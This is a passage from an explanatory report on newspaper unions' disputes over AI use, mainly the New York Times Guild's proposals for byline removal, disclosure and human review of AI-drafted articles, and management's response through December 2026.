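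Neither article mentions a contract right to withhold a byline, so it is unclear whether a Plain Dealer reporter could refuse to take part. One staff member said they were criticized in an annual performance review for not using AI enough, though they had tried to. Given that pressure, the lack of open refusals shows little about how many reporters agree with Quinn.

### The New York Times Guild's proposals

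The union at the New York Times wants its contract to give reporters the right to remove their bylines when the paper has used AI without their knowledge. It has also asked the paper to disclose its use of AI, keep human oversight of it and share the revenue from licensing articles to AI companies.

The byline right would be narrower than it sounds. It would not help the Akron journalists, who knew about the chatbot and whose articles AI had not changed, or a Cleveland reporter who knowingly sends notes to the rewrite desk. If the wording is literal, management at a paper like the Sacramento Bee could get around the right by telling reporters about each AI rewrite in advance. The union at EdSource, the California education outlet, asked for a stronger right based on the reporter's consent rather than knowledge.

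A disclosure rule would make little difference in Akron, where readers can already see that they are using a chatbot, but it would matter more in Cleveland, where the main question is what readers learn about the drafting.

On April 27, Times management rejected or altered proposals that included the one on human oversight. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the company's editorial principles already forbid using generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. Managers did not want to put that rule in a contract because they thought changing technology required flexibility. They offered not to create digital replicas of reporters' voices or likenesses without consent, and they addressed concerns about AI in performance reviews, the problem the Cleveland staff member described.

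The case for flexibility is reasonable for rules about particular tools, which may be out of date before a three-year contract ends. It is less persuasive for human review, since a clause can require a person to check an article without naming any technology. USA Today Co.'s policy already requires human review, but journalists who believed the company was breaking that policy resorted to a petition and a byline protest. If their contract had included the same requirement, they could have filed a grievance.

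After the Times published a book review that turned out to contain plagiarism produced with AI's help, the Times Guild wrote to management that the paper's AI standards were "woefully inadequate" and gave staff little guidance on what "ethical" use meant. A Times spokesperson called the paper's protections "industry-leading".

The dispute was still going on in September, when union members protested over AI protections and health care costs outside the paper's 175th anniversary gala (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*). A week later, Phillips (2026) reported in *PICKET SIGN OF THE WEEK* that the union still considered both issues sticking points. As of early December, neither side appears to have announced an agreement.
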